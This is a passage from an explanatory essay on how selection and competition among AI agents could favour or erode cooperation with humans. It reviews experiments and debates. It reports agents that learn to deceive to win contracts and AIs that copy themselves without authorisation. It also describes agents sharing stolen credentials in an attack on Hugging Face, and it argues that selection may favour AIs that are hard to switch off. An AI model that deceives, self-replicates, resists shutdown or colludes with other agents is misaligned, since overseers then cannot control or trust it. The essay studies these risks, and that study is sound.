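In most of these experiments, the agents knew the rules, so they could work out a good strategy without any selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their populations had twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents did not know that they were in a market, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

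Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money on average. The other market had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote, so an agent lost money if it wrote more than 100 tokens for an answer.

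Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt. To replace each one, the experimenters chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and asked Claude, which also had no information about what the market rewarded, to rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation".

A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the experimenters removed two random agents and replaced them with rewritten copies of random parents, so any steady change would have to come from the rewriting. They ran each condition ten times.

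| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Neither change in the neutral condition was statistically significant, but ten runs could easily be too few to detect a moderate bias. If the rise in accuracy is real, rewriting alone produced about half as much improvement as the market with fines did. Without the neutral condition, researchers might have attributed all of the improvement in the market with fines to selection. By the last round, accuracy was significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, and both accuracy and token use were significantly lower with charges for tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute these three differences to selection, but not the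 higher token use in the market with fines.

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, which never penalised wrong answers. In all three conditions, how much an agent wrote was closely correlated with how much of the problem it worked through (about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The selection was also severe. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

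One surviving prompt from the market with fines began "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant", while one from the other market began "You are a silent calculator".

The agents never interacted, so the experiment can't show whether helping would evolve. It does show that selection can remove a useful trait even when nobody intends it and no agent is trying to do better. Helpfulness could disappear in the same way if it were correlated with something that a market penalised. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the population size and the rewriting instruction in a pilot.

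Agents that know how they are performing can change faster, and in worse directions. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts and could misrepresent their abilities. After each attempt, they reflected on the result and revised their own instructions. Qwen agents with permission to deceive raised their win rate from 12% to 56%, and their lies became more frequent and more serious. When the rules did not mention deception, GPT-5 agents raised their win rate from 6% to 48% and also deceived more. After revising their instructions, agents without explicit permission deceived about as much as agents that had it.

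No agent in that experiment died out or left copies, so the deception is closer to individual agents learning what wins than to natural selection. But if agents pass on their revised instructions, selection can spread whatever they have learned.

### How much of the cooperation came from people?

Language models can be generous without any selection. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2023) describes a December 2022 experiment in which the researchers told text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, that they would buy tokens for its use and that it could share them. The model gave a median of 22% to the human experimenter, 24% to a charity and between 32% and 36% to other AI models. Its gifts to humans followed a pattern similar to people's gifts in the same game. The model probably lost nothing by giving tokens away, but it clearly had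 a habit of sharing that no selection among agents had produced.

That habit could have come from either of two stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, mostly written by people, which produces a base model. The model might cooperate because people in that text do. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, often with rewards for answers that people prefer. This stage, called post-training, might have led the model to cooperate by teaching it to be helpful.

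*M-CARE* (2026) says that comparing base models with their post-trained versions would isolate the effect of post-training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for seven families of fairly small models. Copies of each model played seven games against each other for 200 rounds. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, the post-trained versions cooperated less on average than the base models in all six two-choice games. In a three-player donation game, the base models gave about 54% of the time, models trained on examples gave about 14%, and models with further training on preferences or rewards gave about 10%.

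Post-training also made cooperation fall more when the models could see a longer history. When they could see 40 rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after the last stage. Liu and colleagues suggest that post-trained models may withdraw cooperation after a defection and be slow to resume it, so each withdrawal provokes another.

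However, the base models may not have been cooperating in any meaningful sense. In the donation game, they gave 53% or 54% of the time whether the total benefit to others was 1.1 or 2.4 times the donor's loss, which is close to what random choice would produce. Random choice can't be the whole explanation, since they cooperated 87% of the time in a game where the players had to coordinate on a joint project.

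Evidence from inside a model also suggests that cooperation can appear before post-training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked which move Llama-3-8B favoured in a prisoner's dilemma at successive stages of its computation. In the base model, its leaning towards cooperation reached about 99% and stayed high. In the post-trained version, the final layer shifted the model back towards defection.

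Post-training may have the opposite effect in other models. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Anthropic's leading models cooperated most of the time even in the last round of a game, when people typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time. The paper attributes the differences between companies' models to post-training. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their training text and in other ways.

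Training models to be helpful therefore does not fully explain why they cooperate. Human writing probably explains more, but it also contains plenty of advice on how to exploit people. The models in CoopEval had learned from human writing and gone through post-training, yet they defected almost every time when they played once for their own points. Language models seem to learn a large collection of strategies from people, and the prompt, the rules and selection all affect which ones they use.

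An experiment to separate the effects of selection from those of this inheritance could combine a donation game with Pilgrim and colleagues' controls. The agents would know what giving does, but not that they are under selection. A separate model that knew nothing about the game would rewrite the prompts. The initial prompts would range evenly from selfish to generous. Payoffs would determine which agents left copies in half of the populations, and a lottery would determine this in the other half.

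The experimenters could also control how often agents met others descended from the same initial prompt, without telling them. If giving takes 1 point and provides 3, Hamilton's rule predicts that generosity will spread once relatedness exceeds one third, provided that the agents have no reputations and compete with the whole population. The possible causes would then produce different results:

| Main cause of cooperation | Expected result |
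|---|---|
| Selection | Generosity spreads only when payoffs determine who leaves copies, and only above the predicted relatedness |
| Mutation bias | Generosity spreads under the lottery too |
| Habits from human writing or post-training | Agents give from the start, even with selfish prompts, and relatedness makes little difference |

Running the experiment with a model's base and post-trained versions would show how much post-training contributes. Human writing would still influence both versions, because base models learn from it too. If generosity spread when relatedness was above the predicted level, this would show that selection had favoured it, but the ability to be generous on request would still have come from people. To find out whether selection could produce that ability in an agent that uses language, researchers would need a model that had learned language without learning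 how people treat one another, which may be impossible with human text.

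## Would selection among real AI systems favour altruism towards humans?

Most of the agents described so far could help only one another. Humans, by contrast, carry no copies of an AI's code, weights or prompt. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule is therefore zero, and selection works against any AI that gives up copies of itself purely for a person's benefit. A copy might accept deletion because this keeps customers using others in its lineage, but that would be altruism towards the other copies.

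Selection can still favour helping people if people copy the AIs that help them. In evolutionary terms this is mutual benefit, though an AI selected this way might also care about people for their own sake. Researchers disagree about how long selection will favour helping people, and about which people the AIs would help.

### Why competition might favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that altruism towards humans will not stay advantageous to AIs for long. He expects competition between companies, and between armies, to give people less and less choice about which AIs spread. He also argues that selection usually produces selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense, even if it has no bad intentions.

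Hendrycks thinks AIs will easily meet Lewontin's three conditions. Customers want different things, so AIs will vary. Developers reuse designs, data and training environments, so new AIs will resemble old ones even when training starts from scratch. Some AIs will spread more than others, and Hendrycks expects several unpleasant traits to help an AI spread. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will often earn more. If two AIs are equally useful, the one that is harder to switch off will probably last longer. People may also adopt an AI that only appears useful.

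He argues that competition already erodes safety, and as evidence he compares IBM's 1997 chess program Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect, with language models whose abilities surprise their own developers. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the AIs became more selfish.

Hendrycks then considers whether the mechanisms that support altruism among humans would protect people from AIs.

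| Mechanism | Why Hendrycks expects it to fail |
|---|---|
| Direct and indirect reciprocity | Humans will have little to offer much more capable AIs, which will exchange favours with each other |
| Kin selection | AIs are more closely related to each other than to humans, so they will favour each other |
| Group selection | Groups of AIs will do better without human members, and competition between groups encourages hostility to outsiders |
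| Morality and reason | Moral truths would have to exist, be good for humans, and motivate the AIs that discovered them |

His treatment of kin selection contains two mistakes. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, and he supports his conclusion by noting that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, although the rule does not measure overall similarity. His conclusion still holds, because helping a human cannot spread an AI's variants through that human's offspring. His argument about reciprocity is stronger. It matches the earlier calculation in which a player stops cooperating once it can manage alone, and he accepts that reciprocity might work while AIs are about as capable as people. On morality, he points out that an AI trying to maximise pleasure might replace humans with digital minds that needed less space and energy.

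Hendrycks is more hopeful about training incentives, an artificial conscience, and coalitions that restrain selfish AIs much as foragers restrained bullies. His prediction depends most on whether AIs with weaker constraints spread faster. If fines and lost customers outweigh what an AI gains by breaking rules, competition will favour AIs that obey the rules.

### Are people domesticating AI?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but object that cattle and dogs do too. Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but he bases his conclusion about selfishness on wild animals, whose reproduction nobody controls. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and this harsh selection produced meek dogs.

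According to Boudry and Friederich, AIs are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. AI development also differs from biological evolution because companies borrow ideas from their rivals, change designs in large leaps, and can partly predict what a change will do.

They also deny that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed poor security and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation. But passengers avoid unsafe airlines to protect themselves. If an AI helps its owner by deceiving strangers, the harm falls on other people, and the owner has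 no reason to stop using it.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated animals and AIs can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army that controlled every copy of its AI might select the most lethal copies. Domestication therefore favours AIs that serve whoever does the selecting. Other people benefit only if the selectors care about them, or if laws and customers make the selectors act as if they did.

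An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, when selection was supposed to explain the selfishness. Evolution could be responsible only if deception built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

But selection can produce deceptive behaviour even in agents that start with no selfish aim, as it did with the "false cooperators" among McNally and colleagues' neural networks. Developers judge AIs largely by what they do, so they may favour any AI that looks helpful. Suppose deceptive AIs attract 10% more customers than honest ones, and developers copy each type in proportion to its customers. Deceptive AIs will then spread unless developers catch and withdraw more than one in eleven of them per generation. The domestication argument therefore depends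 on how well developers can detect behaviour they do not want.

Boudry and Friederich concede that the argument fails if AIs "go feral", reproducing without human supervision. If such AIs varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably evolve a drive to survive and dominate. Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. But the competition could continue even then, because if different AIs made different plans, those whose plans produced the most copies would still become more common.

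### How close is uncontrolled evolution?

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the journal *PNAS*, that AI may soon become evolvable. They mean that an AI's components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use could all evolve. They point to programs that breed better prompts and models, learning rules that improve themselves, and agents that reward or deploy themselves.

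This could happen much faster than biological evolution, because AIs can pass on what they have learned. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains that a language model might also work out which ability it needs to replicate, then find code for it and add it to itself, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species.

Müller and colleagues expect that if people lost control of replication, cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation would emerge, as they did even in simple digital worlds such as Tierra. They recommend restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they do not favour deception. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

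They also criticise the comparison with domestic animals. Boudry answered them point by point in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and published a shorter version as a letter in *PNAS* in July 2026.

They first object that farmers select cows for milk, which does not make cows harder to control, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better at chess than any human without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are weak evidence about AI agents because they can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to send messages, spend money and run code.

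They also object that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and later users may select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan, and that their different aims produced many kinds of dog. Harm from an AI bred to be addictive would come from its breeders' greed, as it does with cigarettes. But breeders with different aims can select for the same trait. The operators of a trading agent and a spam agent would both lose money whenever their agent was switched off, so both might prefer versions that are hard to stop.

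Müller and colleagues think some current methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving closer to uncontrolled evolution. That system uses a language model to rewrite coding agents, then tests the new versions. Boudry points out that people chose the tests and so still decide what counts as success.

Boudry nevertheless thinks that self-replicating AIs will probably escape at some point, through accident or malice. He accepts Müller and colleagues' warning that attempts to remove them would favour those best at evading removal. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs hunting the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is partly because many parasites need living hosts, and an AI that could maintain its own computers would not need living humans. Boudry acknowledges that humans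 drove several large animal species to extinction, but replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas humans would have domesticated AIs.

In their published answer, Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if an AI fails disastrously once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. If the AI is then given a million tasks a day, it will cause about one disaster a day on average. Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They want regulation before the danger is certain, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

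Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that testing behaviour carries some risk, but says that breeders have always worked this way. He also objects that precaution can do harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although it prevented more clots than it caused. He denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, because their future copies do not depend on whether they fool anyone. That may be true of a single conversation, but if developers build on the models that customers prefer, a tendency to mislead customers in ways they like could affect which models have successors.

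Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree mainly about how soon AIs could sustain a population without people. That depends on whether their copies can make further copies that differ, compete and pass on their differences. An AI copying itself once does not show this. Rana and Singh propose adding an assessment of "evolvability" to existing checks. The assessment would examine both the model and the whole system around it.

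An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how some of these conditions can arise. During tests in 2026, AI agents set up a shared message board and used it to exchange stolen credentials and ways of breaking in. According to *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), a later agent adopted an earlier one's findings, including a mistaken belief about how the testers were scoring the task, and then organised hundreds of other agents. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". The reports do not suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself, but plans and beliefs spread between agents, which Chassang compares to cultural evolution.

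### Who would benefit if AIs cooperated?

Even if evolving AIs became very cooperative, they might cooperate only with each other. Chassang, an economist, studies this problem with a farming game. Some AI farmers grow barley and others grow hops, and they must trade to make beer. Each farmer decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expanding the farm. Farms that invest more leave more copies of their principles.

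Selection works against simple generosity here. Suppose 99% of farms give away half their beer and invest the other half, while the remaining 1% invest all of theirs. If each group's share of the next generation is proportional to the total it invested, only about 9% of farms are generous after ten generations.

Farms can punish selfishness by refusing to trade with farms that give nothing to humans. In human groups, punishing cheats can benefit the whole group, because its members share the results of cooperation. But beer that goes to humans does not help any farm expand, so generous farms have to enforce a rule that slows the growth of them all.

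Enforcement, like punishment, can also break down if farms that trade with anybody replace those that check their partners. Chassang solves this with a stricter rule, under which farms trade only with farms that give to humans and also apply this rule to their own partners. In a very large population, a rare selfish farm then has almost no trading partners and disappears.

This works only while the enforcers have a large majority. Suppose they give away half their beer, and a share *u* of farms is selfish. An enforcer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − *u* and invests half of its beer. A selfish farm finds a partner with probability *u* and invests everything. Enforcers therefore expand faster only if

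½(1 − *u*) > *u*

so selfish farms must make up less than a third of the population. If the enforcers kept all their beer and simply refused to trade with outsiders, they would need only half. AIs can therefore sustain a club that benefits its own members more easily than one that also supports humans.

This difference becomes very large in a small population with rare mutations. If mutations are equally likely in both directions, a population of 11 farms is made up of enforcers only about 0.1% of the time and is entirely selfish for nearly all the rest.

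Chassang proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which only give to humans and exclude selfish farms when enforcers are a large enough majority. When they are in a minority, they behave selfishly and so are at no disadvantage. Under suitable conditions, the population then consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. Humans would still receive nothing whenever selfish farms were common.

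Chassang also ran the game with language-model agents, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and every farm followed a short written constitution that the model revised after each round. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution. The table shows averages from ten runs of each type.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total given to humans | Total produced |
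|---|---|---|---|
| Give half to humans | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuse selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Also require partners to enforce the rule | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Requiring partners to enforce the rule raised the share that humans received but hardly changed the amount, because farms turned down so many trades. With the first three constitutions, humans received only about 6% of the beer in the last 20 rounds. Giving declined under pragmatic enforcement too. Many farms were still refusing trades at the end, even though the giving that these refusals were supposed to protect had declined.

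Selection may not have caused all of this decline. In every round, each farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, and a constitution could have up to ten principles. If each of the ten places was equally likely to be chosen, this rewriting alone would have removed the original sharing rule from about 92% of lineages by the end. The differences between constitutions are better evidence of selection, because all of them were rewritten at the same rate. But the enforcers' extra rules mentioned giving to humans, which may have prompted the model to give.

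The arrangement depends on farms being able to read each other's constitutions before they trade. Concern for others can survive when it is visible, as the earlier models of preferences showed, and Chassang points out that designers can choose how visible an AI's preferences are. But publishing a constitution does not prove that an AI follows it in every decision, and checking whether it does might expose a company's trade secrets. Agents could judge each other by their past choices instead.

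Letting AIs read each other's principles would not necessarily help humans, because AIs could also refuse to deal with those that gave resources away. The threat of exclusion also wouldn't deter an AI that doesn't need partners. For example, a farm that grew both barley and hops could ignore everyone else's rules. Chassang's proposal therefore depends most on whether AIs can verify each other's principles and whether they continue to need each other.

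### Could humans and AIs become one evolutionary unit?

Humans would not need AIs to be altruistic if AIs could leave copies only by helping humans reproduce. Evolution has joined separate organisms in this way before. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and now they reproduce only inside cells. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that humans and AI might become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination.

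Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes what this would require. People and their AI devices would have to affect each other's fitness and keep adapting to each other. Children would also have to inherit a copy of what was on their parents' devices. An AI that helped its owner raise more children would then leave more copies of itself.

This would align the interests of humans and AIs only if AIs passed mainly from parents to children. Suppose a device raises the average number of children its owners have from 2 to 2.2. Its share of the population would grow by at most 10% in a human generation of 25 years or more. A company, by contrast, can copy an AI onto a million devices in a day. AIs that spread mostly this way can succeed by appealing to new customers, even if their present owners have no children. People today generally get their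 AI from companies rather than their parents.

Shared reproduction would not guarantee that people were happy either, because an AI could spread by persuading its owners to have more children than they wanted. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a human and an AI that evolved as one unit would still need further organisation before they thought as one.

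Hendrycks's objection to mixed groups applies here too, because an AI that could reproduce without humans might do better alone. Mitochondria can no longer live outside the cell, since most of the genes they would need have moved to its nucleus or disappeared, but an AI that can run on any suitable computer could still separate from humans.
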